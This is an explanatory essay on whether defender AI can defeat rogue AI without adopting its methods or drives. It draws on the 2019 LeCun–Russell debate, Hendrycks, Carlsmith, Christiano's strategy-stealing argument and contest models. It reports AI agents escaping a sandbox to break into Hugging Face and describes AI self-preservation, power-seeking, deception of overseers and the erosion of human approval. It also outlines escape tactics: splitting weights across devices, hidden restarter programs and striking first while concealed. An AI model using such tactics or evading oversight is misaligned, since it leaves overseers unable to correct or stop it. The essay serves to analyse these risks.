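# Can AI defenders beat rogue AI without copying it?

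## What is the dispute, and what would count as copying a rogue AI?

Rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the interests of the people around it. Defender AI is an AI system that follows its legitimate operators, who use it to prevent, find or stop rogue AI. Researchers have argued since at least 2016 about whether defender AI could reliably win against rogue AI. Supporters of the idea compare defender AI to a police force. Critics fear that a long contest between evenly matched sides would make defender AI resemble rogue AI, leaving the public with two dangerous systems. The dispute depends largely on what "resemble" means and what counts as winning, and the best-known exchange on the subject settled neither question.

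### The 2019 exchange

In September 2019 Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence can serve whatever goal their builders set. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and a reader later preserved the comments as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

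Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered with a toy model. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability *p*, however small, of switching the agent off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone, and for certain if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy, even though nobody gave the agent hatred or a survival instinct. The general claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals of survival and power is called instrumental convergence.

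LeCun replied with a list of safeguards. Most were about design, and he argued that only very foolish engineers would leave safety terms out of the objective or leave themselves no way to add new ones. His last safeguard, in case design failed, was a second machine whose only job was to neutralise the rogue one. He said it "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones.

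Zador challenged the toy model by supposing that pressing the button brings retaliation, which stops the agent with probability *q*. Pressing is then worthwhile only when *q* is smaller than *p*. He suggested that humans could raise *q* by building "protector robots" whose sole aim would be to prevent other robots from killing people, and which would be at least as well armed as the robots they watched. Russell called this solution "frankly terrifying" and said that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. He also said he had claimed only that pressing was optimal in the model as he defined it.

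Russell did not explain the remark. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, took it to mean that defensive robots would have explicit weapons and could also be misaligned, pursuing goals other than those their makers intended. LeCun objected to the military picture, writing that defensive AI would be like police with jurisdiction over AI systems and never over humans. That answers the worry about weapons better than the worry about misalignment, because a limit on jurisdiction protects people only as long as the defender obeys it. LeCun also proposed that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems. Bengio replied that when one model learns to judge another, its judgements tend to be biased.

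### The specialised-machine argument

LeCun had made the argument before, half in jest, in a Facebook post wrapped in mock tags reading "not being really serious", which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that narrow systems already beat people at chess and could pick out one face among millions. He argued that if someone built a malevolent general AI, others would merely need a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given equal computing resources, the narrow system would devote all of them to the fight, while the general one would have to use some of them to take over the world. Muehlhauser accepted that the post wasn't serious and didn't respond to the proposal, which LeCun repeated without the tags in 2019.

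Simple arithmetic shows what the argument delivers. Let each side have computing power *C*, and let the rogue system spend a share *s* of it on protecting itself. The hunter brings *C* to the fight and the rogue brings *sC*, so the hunter outspends the rogue by a factor of 1/*s*. A rogue system that spends 40 percent on its own protection faces an opponent with two and a half times as much. (LeCun gave no figures; these are only an illustration.)

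"Every time" is a much stronger claim than that, and it needs three further assumptions. The first is that *s* stays low. A rogue system under attack could drop its other projects and put everything into survival, which would reduce the factor to 1. The second is that the hunter has nothing else to do. A defender that must also guard hospitals and power grids splits its resources too. The third is that specialised machines always beat general ones. This assumption rested on examples such as chess, where the rules never change, and current security practice is mixed. Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that Microsoft, Google and others have introduced AI models focused on cybersecurity, but that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, uses frontier and open-weight models to find software flaws.

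By 2024 LeCun had changed the argument. In an interview with TIME that January, he described the future as "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good systems taking down badly behaved ones as police or armies do. His argument no longer relied on equal computing power. The good side would win because it was smarter, and it would stay smarter by progressing faster, which was his case for releasing AI models openly. His interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that American police keep a legal monopoly even though many people own very powerful weapons. The two versions of his argument need separate tests because the newer one requires the defenders to hold a lead, while the older one has them winning from an equal position.

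### From a Facebook thread to an industry programme

Using AI to restrain AI is now a mainstream proposal. In September 2026, Bomey and Sabin found executives, researchers and security professionals who favoured using AI to write guardrails, secure systems, build safer training environments, and investigate and stop rogue agents. Nvidia had just announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and quarantining them if necessary. A series of security incidents had prompted this support. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used another AI model to assess the attack.

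The 2019 opponents still disagreed after the incidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the agents had done what people asked and blamed the "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), traced such behaviour to training. Nobody gives a system the goal of survival, he wrote, but staying in operation and gaining control help it reach almost any other goal.

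Some writers reject the word "rogue". Archer and Suhendra (2026) do so in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, though they grant that the systems pose risks. The definition given at the start avoids part of this dispute because it refers to control and harm, not motive. Agents that break into another company's systems against the wishes of everyone responsible for the agents count as rogue under it for as long as the break-in lasts, whether the cause was a poor sandbox or a learned subgoal.

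Official definitions mostly concern loss of control, which is broader than rogue AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it. A defender faces an opponent only in the second case, and those opponents vary widely. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves "rogue AI" for a sophisticated, power-seeking system that is deeply embedded in infrastructure. It calls a system too weak to be hard to contain a "nuisance rogue", and has another name for a swarm of modest self-replicating agents that are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere. All three are rogue AI in the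 broader sense, but a defence that works against one may fail against another.

### Parity and balance

Capability parity means that the AI systems on both sides are about equally skilled. LeCun's condition in 2019 was instead parity of computing power, which he expected to make the defender *more* skilled at the one task that mattered. The fear that the two sides will come to resemble each other applies to capability parity. If neither side can outthink the other, each has a reason to adopt whatever works for its opponent, and the two grow more alike. This process, convergence between opponents, is distinct from instrumental convergence, which a single system could show without an opponent.

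The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of an attacker's spending. If it takes ten million dollars of defense to offset a million dollars of attack, a defender with five times the attacker's budget still has too little. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio used this idea to answer the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He was not at all sure that a majority of good systems would defeat a minority of rogue ones, since a rogue system can strike first and choose the kind of attack that most favors the attacker.

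The balance can also differ between parts of the same conflict. In LeCun's duel, the hunter attacks and the rogue system defends itself. Conditions that favour attack would help the hunter but make it harder for defenders to protect everything the rogue system might attack.

### Three kinds of imitation

A defender can copy a rogue AI by matching its skills, by using its methods or by taking on its drives.

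Matching skills means being able to do what the opponent can do. If a rogue system can find unknown flaws in software, a defender that finds the same flaws has copied that skill. But the defender can use the skill without doing harm, by reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers, who can fix it. Commercial security services already look for flaws in this way.

A defender copies a rogue AI's methods when it acts the way the rogue AI does. For example, a rogue AI may spread by copying itself onto computers without their owners' permission. A defender that pursues it by doing the same has copied its method, whatever the defender's purpose. Gruetzemacher discusses one such proposal, "digital vermin" that would rapidly colonise computer systems and compete with a rogue AI for resources. Antivirus software also runs on millions of machines, but it doesn't copy this method because the machines'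 owners or administrators chose to install it.

A defender takes on its opponent's drives when it comes to pursue the same things, such as power or its own survival. It has copied a drive if it resists when its operators try to shut it down, or gathers computing power and access that its task does not require. "Drive" here means a stable pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. Bengio likewise uses "seek" to mean that a system behaves *as if* it pursued whatever its training rewarded.

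Lists of AI dangers often don't separate methods from drives. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists self-replication, which is a method, with power-seeking, which is a drive, among the possible sources of lost control. A defender could have all of its opponent's skills without self-replicating or seeking power. The critics worry that it could start with only the skills and acquire the methods and drives under pressure. Bengio's reading of Russell concerned drives, since a misaligned defender is dangerous even if it has so far used only lawful methods.

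### Three meanings of winning

LeCun used the words "destroy", "neutralize" and "taking them down", which all suggest eliminating the rogue system. His comparison with the police suggests a more modest goal, because no police force has ended crime. Gruetzemacher's plan for handling an AI that has already escaped helps distinguish the possible goals.

Eradication means that no working copy of the rogue AI remains and none can return. Gruetzemacher calls this step threat neutralisation and says it is hard because a rogue system could split its weights, the numbers that make up the model, across many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that follows the news. The program would restart the system when it found signs that the authorities were relaxing their emergency measures. The only sure remedy Gruetzemacher sees is to leave some or all of those measures in place indefinitely,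 and he doubts that any society would choose this short of a near-existential disaster.

Suppression means keeping down both the number of rogue systems and the harm they do. It resembles Gruetzemacher's containment, in which the rogue AI may survive but can no longer operate freely. He warns that this leaves a lasting burden, because the threat may return almost in full once the restrictions end.

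Survival means that society withstands an attack and recovers, even if the defenders never find the attacker. Gruetzemacher's resilience measures, such as secure food supplies and backup power, serve this goal. They also make it easier for governments to order drastic shutdowns, since a shutdown does less damage where people have prepared for it.

The defenders' goal affects how much they need to copy a rogue AI. Storing food and installing backup generators involve no copying, but eradicating the rogue AI may require an AI that searches other people's machines for it. Gruetzemacher expects that such an AI would have to be about as unconstrained as the rogue AI.

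### The four claimed advantages

Those who think that defenders can win without imitation point to structural advantages, meaning edges that come from a side's position and not from greater intelligence. Four recur in the debate:

- **Scale.** Defender AIs would outnumber rogue ones, because most people and organisations would run AI systems for lawful ends.
- **Legal authority.** Defenders can act openly under the law, and governments can order companies to isolate systems or shut them down.
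- **Compute.** Defenders and their allies own most of the data centres and chips that advanced AI needs, and can deny them to a rogue system.
- **Human cooperation.** People can report what they see, repair their own systems and give defenders access, while a rogue AI has to deceive, pay or coerce the people whose help it needs.

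## Why might equal capability push defenders to copy rogue AI?

The argument that capability parity pushes defenders towards imitation has five premises:

1. Defender AI and rogue AI are about equally skilled.
2. The law or the defenders' own operators forbid defenders some methods that work.
3. Each restraint costs a defender some performance.
4. Defenders that relax their restraints therefore do better against rogue AI.
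5. Operators and governments keep, copy or fund the defenders that do better.

If the cycle repeats, each generation of defenders has fewer restraints than the one before, until defenders behave much like the rogue AI they fight.

The premises support different kinds of imitation. Equal skill is one kind, but it gives a defender no reason to copy anything else. The premises about restraint identify which methods a defender could copy and why copying them might help, but they don't imply that the defender's goals would change. For example, a police officer who searches a house without a warrant may still want only to catch the thief.

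Operators introduce drives when they choose defenders by their results, because they get the whole system, including dispositions that nobody checked. If a defender won more often because it hoarded computing power, anyone who copies it copies the hoarding too.

The alignment tax is researchers' term for the speed, money or performance an AI system gives up to stay safe, lawful and under human control. They expect a tax because the set of all possible actions includes the lawful ones, so the best action overall is at least as good for winning as the best lawful action. The tax is the gap between the two. It can't be negative if other people react the same way to a restrained system as to an unrestrained one, but it is zero whenever the best action is lawful. The premise that *each* restraint carries a tax is therefore too strong, since some restraints may carry none most of the time.

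### Sources of the argument

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, described a similar pattern among states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states, so falling behind their rivals is dangerous. Waltz expected them to copy their competitors' military practices and doctrines, even when these clashed with their ideologies, as they might for a revolutionary regime. He thought that states' conduct would grow more alike than their cultures, regimes or histories. This supports the fear that defenders will copy methods, but it also suggests that opponents can fight in the same way and still want different things. Methods and aims aren't fully separate, though, because Waltz also thought that competition socialises states into its norms.

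Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Defender AI would probably meet all three. Companies would sell defenders with different settings, developers would build each version on the last, and customers would buy more of whatever had the best record. The systems don't need to reproduce, because a company that imitates a rival's product also meets the second condition.

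In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get *caught* breaking it. The second group of agents may break the law only rarely, but they do better whenever breaking it helps and nobody would notice. Companies with less capable agents then copy the more capable designs. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and self-preserving, so his argument covers drives as well as methods. At the extreme, systems that can edit their own values would come to value only their own spread, which he calls fitness convergence.

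Hendrycks supports this argument with reasoning, historical examples and invented scenarios, not with experiments on competing agents. His three conditions are also easy to meet. He points out that web browsers meet them, and Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft based its own browser on the same technology. Users got better browsers as a result. The traits that spread depend on what the people choosing can measure, so operators who measured lawful conduct as carefully as they counted captures would select for both. Hendrycks replies that such measurement fails against a system that behaves well only when tested. He compares such a system to Volkswagen's cars, whose software changed how the engine ran during emissions tests.

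The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related problem in a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?* He asked whether good values might lose even if people could align AI perfectly. He worried most about rivals with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Agents with good values may be at a disadvantage against such rivals if they refuse to lie, cheat or steal, have to protect frail human beings, or stop to reflect where a rival would act. These disadvantages come from the values themselves, so better alignment techniques wouldn't remove them. They may be exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an equally effective one.

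Ordinary rivals in an arms race would both gain from an agreement to stop, but Carlsmith's locusts would refuse one because they want growth and weapons for their own sake. He also wrote that valuing power for itself, and not merely as a means, may give an agent a competitive advantage, so competition gradually pushes agents to value it that way.

Carlsmith conceded that it was "a little cheat-sy" to pick the most threatening rival values, since real competition may never produce them. He also said that competitiveness isn't a single scale, because a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. He was discussing the very long term, including races to settle other galaxies. The talk gives good reasons to think that restraint *can* be a handicap, but weak evidence about how much it would hinder a defender chasing a rogue AI through ordinary computer networks.

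### Four pressures on defenders

The argument is easier to judge with particular restraints in view. The sequences below are hypothetical, although Hendrycks describes some of the steps.

**Speed.** Suppose a defender needs a person's approval before it isolates a computer. A rogue AI can copy itself elsewhere in seconds, before the approval arrives. The operators therefore start approving routine isolations in advance. These go well, so they extend advance approval to larger actions, such as cutting off a whole data centre. Eventually, people only read the logs after the defender has acted. Hendrycks expects businesses to drop human oversight in a similar way, because the checks look inefficient after months or years without a correction.

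He also gives a wartime example. Commanders believe that giving their AI systems more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if they hold back while the enemy does not. Assuming autonomy otherwise guarantees victory, it is the better choice if losing control is less than ten times as bad as losing the war. But if holding back meant only a 20 percent chance of defeat, autonomy would make sense only if losing control were less than twice as bad as defeat, and Hendrycks thinks losing control could end in human extinction.

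A defender that acts without waiting for approval has copied a method. It isn't rogue as long as its operators can still stop it.

**Secrecy.** If a defender's detection rules are public, a rogue AI can practise against them. Operators therefore withhold the rules from the public, and then from outside auditors who might leak them. Next they deploy defenders that deceive, for example by posing as a vulnerable computer or a willing accomplice. Few people can then check what a defender does, so a defender that hides its violations has as clean a record as one that commits none. Operators may even prefer the defender that hides violations if it catches more rogue AIs.

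People can also lose some control over AI when nobody means to hide anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret.

**Self-copying.** A defender that runs only where owners have installed it can't follow a rogue AI onto other machines. Its operators might first ask each owner for permission, which is slow. They might then seek standing permission to install copies in an emergency, and finally let the defender decide where it needs a copy. Hendrycks lists the ability to copy itself onto other computers among the harmful features that could give an AI an edge. A defender that spreads this way may be hard to shut down, even if it isn't disposed to resist, because a recall could miss some copies.

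**Acquiring resources.** A defender needs more computing power to run more copies of itself, and asking its operator for it takes time. To avoid the delay, the operator might first give it a reserve, then a budget to rent its own machines, and eventually the authority to take over machines during an attack. Defenders with large reserves would win more often, so their operators might give them even larger ones.

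This pressure most directly changes defenders' drives. A defender that gathers resources at every opportunity will usually be better prepared than one that gathers only what the task requires, so an operator who looks only at results will tend to keep the first. The gradual push towards valuing power that Carlsmith describes would then affect defenders too. Experiments are needed to test whether training a model for such results changes its drives.

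### Arms races in biology

Opponents can escalate for a long time without becoming alike. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) classifies arms races by whether the two sides belong to the same species and whether the race is symmetric. Males competing for mates are in a symmetric race, in which both sides improve at the same thing. Cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use are in an asymmetric race, because the cuckoo benefits from laying eggs that go unnoticed while the host benefits from spotting them.

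Predators and prey are also in an asymmetric race. Foxes and rabbits may both evolve to run faster, which is a kind of matching, but rabbits don't evolve to hunt foxes. The contest between defender AI and rogue AI is much the same when one side searches and the other hides. Defenders would naturally respond to a hidden copy of a rogue AI by building a better detector, and a hidden copy of the defender would often be useless.

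Dawkins and Krebs thought that symmetric arms races between species were unlikely to be important, because competing species tend to diverge. They also listed several possible outcomes of an arms race, none of which requires the two sides to become alike. One side may die out, or one may reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into a mutual optimum, as flowers and bees did, or the race may cycle endlessly.

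However, the companies that make defender AI may be in a symmetric race with each other. They sell to the same customers and compete at the same task, so each has a reason to match the others' shortcuts. Competition from rival vendors could push a company to drop restraints even when a rogue AI's methods would be useless to a defender.

Biology can also help with the question of how strong the pressure is. Dawkins and Krebs proposed the "life-dinner principle": prey run for their lives while predators run only for their dinner, so selection should be stronger on the prey. By this reasoning a hunted rogue AI would adapt faster than its hunters. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the principle mathematically and found that other factors easily override it, especially the relative numbers of the two sides. In their first model,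 the strength of selection on prey is

*S* = *aM* / (*μN* + *apM*)

where *M* is the number of predators, *N* the number of prey, *a* the rate at which each predator attacks, *p* the share of attacks that succeed, and *μ* the rate at which prey die from other causes. To take made-up values, let *a* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1. Selection on the prey is then about 0.67 when there is one predator for each prey animal, but only about 0.01 when there is one for every hundred. Abundant prey evolve little in response to a rare enemy.

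A rogue AI that attacks society is like a predator, and the defenders are like its prey. If rogue AI is rare, and customers mostly replace defenders because of price, false alarms or legal trouble, contests with rogue AI will have little effect on which defenders survive. But when predators and prey die only from their contests with each other, selection is equally strong on both, at 1/*p*. Defenders would be in a similar position if their operators judged them only by their record against rogue AI.

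The comparison with rabbits and foxes is limited because developers can copy an opponent's code, unlike rabbits, which can't copy a fox's genes. One catastrophic attack could also lead a government to change the rules for every defender at once, even if such attacks had been rare.

### The cost of copying

States can copy one another deliberately, so they offer a closer test. Horowitz (2010) argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to build or buy the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. In his dissertation of the same name, he wrote that states that find this too expensive or difficult can instead counter the innovation, form alliances or shift towards neutrality.

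Aircraft carriers fit the theory well. Most countries never tried to match the American carrier fleet after the Second World War. They much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose alliances with the United States instead. But some states copied when it suited them. Germany built dreadnoughts, the new battleships of the early twentieth century, and gained on Britain partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

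Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, where the main obstacle was organisation rather than money. Al-Qaeda adopted the tactic, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded by other means, did not. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on international security, objected that he had used a group's age to measure its flexibility and argued that size would be a better measure. Their objection weakens the evidence from terrorist groups but not the evidence from the naval cases.

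Software is much cheaper to copy than an aircraft carrier. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) suggests that military AI based on commercial technology could spread quickly, while systems that depend on defence research or enormous computing power would spread more slowly. Defenders might therefore be able to adopt a rogue AI's self-copying technique at almost no expense.

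A police force or a regulated company, at least, would still have to change its legal reviews, contracts and chain of command before its AI could break into other people's machines. A start-up could move sooner because it would have fewer procedures to change, just as Germany had less of an old fleet to replace.

Copying may also help a defender less than expected. As Horowitz noted in the 2018 article, machine guns helped the attacker when only one side had them. Once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped create the stalemate of the trenches. A defender that adopts a rogue AI's methods could likewise face a harsher fight without improving its odds.

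### Which premises need equal resources

Two AI systems can be equally skilled even if one has a thousand times as many machines. Bans on certain methods, such as a law against breaking into computers, also apply to defenders regardless of their resources. A restraint still takes useful options away from a well-resourced defender, even one that can easily manage without them.

The claim that less restrained defenders do better assumes that the two sides have roughly equal resources, if "better" means winning contests that a restrained defender would lose. Between evenly matched sides, a small loss of performance can decide the outcome. If the defenders have far more computing power and staff, they may win even with restraint, and dropping it would only let them win faster or with fewer resources.

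As one remedy, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that band together, with human help, to stop any one system from seizing too much power. This works only while no single system is stronger than all the others combined, and he warns that the group's members might collude against people.

Extra resources do the least to relieve the pressure to act quickly. A larger budget can pay for more people to approve defenders' actions and more defenders in place before an attack, but it can't make one person read a request much faster.

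Whether operators keep and fund the looser defenders depends on their motives. Operators who fear defeat may feel they have to, and that fear is strongest when resources are equal. Operators who expect to win can insist on lawful defenders, but nothing forces them to. If customers rank products only by how many rogue agents they catch or how quickly they catch them, vendors will have a reason to loosen their systems, even when defenders as a whole far outmatch rogue AI.

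## How large a lead in compute and resources makes up for methods defenders may not use?

The best-known formal argument about a large lead in resources assumes that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent. It concludes that humans should expect to keep their 99 percent. But this conclusion depends on humans being able to copy whatever the AI does, so the argument can't show how large a lead would make up for methods that defenders may not copy.

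### The symmetry argument

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examined what it takes for granted.

Humans with 99 times the AI's resources could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If the rules of the contest treat everyone alike, the total amount of influence is fixed, and every group uses the same strategy as the AI, then each of the hundred players can expect one hundredth of the influence. The humans together can expect 99 percent. They don't need to work out the best strategy themselves, because each group can use any better one that the AI finds.

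This argument helps a narrow majority much less. With 60 percent of the resources, humans can form only one group as large as an AI with 40 percent, and the remaining 20 percent has nobody to match. A simple game shows how a majority can lose. Five players each choose black or white, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller one. Two players team up against the other three and always choose different colours from each other. If two of the three also choose different colours from each other, the fifth player ends up in the larger group whichever colour they choose. Each pair then gains a dollar and the fifth player loses two, so the team of three loses a dollar overall. It loses more if all three choose the same colour.

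The argument applies outside such games only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, meaning that each group has a strategy as good as the AI's. Christiano thought this most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can copy another AI's way of making money exactly, except that the money goes to its own side. He also required that the humans gain "flexible" influence, which they can decide how to use later.

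This kind of copying involves skills and methods but not goals, so it is little help to a defender that isn't allowed to use the rogue AI's methods. A lawful group could still match the rogue AI with a different strategy that worked equally well, but symmetry no longer guarantees that it has one.

Like Carlsmith, Christiano saw that scruples could be a handicap. He wrote that strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably break the assumption unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. He also thought a majority coalition could simply stop a minority from doing something bad. Defenders hope to do this, but the claim that they can needs separate support, because a proof that relies on copying doesn't show whether stopping the minority would succeed.

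### Where the guarantee breaks down

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered alignment the most important. If people can build intelligent AI only with some useless goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, then building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that humans who held 99 percent of resources would probably keep that share if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. But he wasn't sure how they would reach that position, since he usually worried about scenarios in which people failed to solve alignment and unaligned AI gained most of the resources.

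Defenders are also at a disadvantage because humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and it doesn't need the clean air and working ecosystems that humans do. Christiano noted that AI may also be vulnerable in ways humans are not, because it depends on complex infrastructure. People can also be manipulated. If a defender AI does whatever its operators want, a rogue AI can redirect it by changing the operators' minds.

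Threats can give a small group far more than its share. Christiano imagined a world in which 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, and the other 99 percent can't copy the threat. He was unsure how serious this problem was but could imagine it being a big deal. He worried less about reckless AIs, which accept a risk of destroying the world in order to use productive methods that cautious agents avoid, because causing extinction on purpose seemed much easier than causing it by accident. That reasoning covers only extinction, and a reckless rogue AI could do a lot of damage short of that while spreading.

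Coordination may also favour the minority. AI systems with simple, explicit values could agree on a compromise and act together, while humans remain divided into groups that don't trust one another. Christiano thought people had reasonable remedies. They could share out what a coalition produces, let members vote against certain uses of it, or hold lotteries to concentrate influence among fewer people.

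Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argued that people make strategic mistakes, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that overrides them. He added that people can't steal a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that users could give a broad instruction, such as telling the AI to acquire influence they can use later. Dai thought this equivocated between narrow preferences, which make an AI safer, and broad ones, which make it competitive. An operator of defender AI faces much the same choice. Approving each step limits the defender to plans the operator can follow, while giving a broad instruction removes part of the operator's check on the defender.

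The symmetry argument would fail if a rogue AI could strike first while still hidden, because it depends on all players choosing at the same moment and on no player being able to remove another from the game. Real conflicts are often more like a duel, in which copying an opponent's decision to shoot first is useless once the opponent has fired. If a rogue AI with 1 percent of resources could disable everyone else in a single strike, it would end up with everything. The majority could have struck first instead, but only if it knew that it had an opponent. A rogue AI therefore has good reason to stay hidden until it is ready.

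This objection depends on whether so small a force could deliver a decisive blow and whether it could prepare one unnoticed, and the 99 percent figure covers neither. Christiano's points about fragility and recklessness partly overlap with this objection. Still, a resource lead protects defenders only if they survive long enough to use it.

### The price of restraint

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which are formulas that turn the efforts of two sides into each side's probability of winning. A common version, with a term added for restraint, is

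*P* = (*eD*)^*m* / ((*eD*)^*m* + *R*^*m*)

where *P* is the defenders' probability of winning, *D* and *R* are the resources of the defenders and the rogue AI, and *e* is the share of their effectiveness that defenders keep under restraint. If *e* is 0.1, defenders need ten machines to do what they could do with one if they had no restraints. The exponent *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When it is 1, the odds of winning equal the ratio of effective resources. A larger *m* makes the stronger side's victory more certain, and an *m* close to zero leaves the result mostly to luck.

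If *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.1, a lead of 99 to 1 gives the defenders effective resources of 9.9 against 1, and they win 91 percent of the time. A lead of 90 to 10 gives them 9 against 10, and they win only 47 percent of the time. The table gives the defenders' chances for other illustrative values.

| Effectiveness kept (*e*) | 99 to 1, *m* = 1 | 90 to 10, *m* = 1 | 99 to 1, *m* = 2 | 90 to 10, *m* = 2 |
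|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 82% | 99.96% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 47% | 99% | 45% |

Defenders have an even chance when their lead equals 1/*e*, whatever the value of *m*. If restraint halves their effectiveness, they need twice the rogue AI's resources to draw level, and if it costs them nine tenths, they need ten times as much. For better odds, the required lead is

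*D*/*R* = (1/*e*) × (*P*/(1 − *P*))^(1/*m*)

At *e* = 0.1, a 99 percent chance of winning takes a lead of 990 to 1 when *m* is 1, but only about 100 to 1 when *m* is 2. More decisive contests, those with a higher *m*, therefore favor restrained defenders if their lead is well above 1/*e*. Below 1/*e*, a higher *m* hurts them, so their chances at 90 to 10 fall from 47 to 45 percent in the bottom row.

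The value of *e* would vary with the restraint and the case. A ban on entering other people's machines hardly weakens a defender that the owners are willing to install. It could make the defender almost useless if the rogue AI is running on machines whose owners nobody can reach. No single value of *e* can represent a wait for human approval, because extra machines can't shorten the wait.

Spending resources on other goals reduces the defenders' effective lead, just as giving up methods does. In one of Christiano's examples, unaligned AI spends all of its 1 percent of resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99 percent. He wouldn't be too surprised if the AI then ended up with about 10 percent of the influence. If defenders commit a tenth of their resources to the fight and restraint also makes those resources a tenth as effective, a lead of 99 to 1 gives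 them slightly less than an even chance.

The formula also describes a single contest with one winner, whereas defenders who must protect many targets at once would have to win many contests. It leaves out surprise and mutual destruction.

### Who holds the compute

Defenders' potential lead in computing power is very large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. In January 2026, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* that global AI compute had passed 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. These estimates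 don't cover every chip, and the unit is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a particular task.

A rogue AI with 1 percent of that total would have about 150,000 H100 equivalents, more than the roughly 103,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2023, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The rogue AI in the 99 to 1 example would therefore be a formidable opponent. Against a rogue AI with 1,500 H100 equivalents, defenders would have a lead of about 10,000 to 1. With *m* = 1, they would win 99.9 percent of the time even if they kept only a tenth of their effectiveness.

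However, defenders may have compute that they aren't using for defence. Epoch AI estimated that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents between them in December 2025, or around two fifths of the world total. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving its products and doing research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their hardware, so redirecting it in an emergency could involve their cloud providers too. The useful lead therefore depends on how much compute defenders have already committed to defence or could redirect to it before the contest is over.

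Concentration can make compute easier to defend or to withhold. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, few enough for governments to deal with individually if they have legal means of cutting off a rogue AI. But concentration also means that defenders could lose a lot of compute by losing one owner. If a rogue AI gained control of a company with a quarter of the world's compute, the defenders' lead would shrink to 3 to 1. At *e* = 0.1 and *m* = 1, their chance of winning would be 23 percent.

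### How long a lead lasts

A lead can disappear if the rogue AI grows faster than the defenders. Suppose the rogue AI's resources double every two months and the defenders' every four. The ratio between them then halves every four months, and a lead of 99 to 1 disappears in about 26 months. Restrained defenders have less time, because at *e* = 0.1 they need a lead of 10 to 1 for an even chance, and they fall below that after about 13 months.

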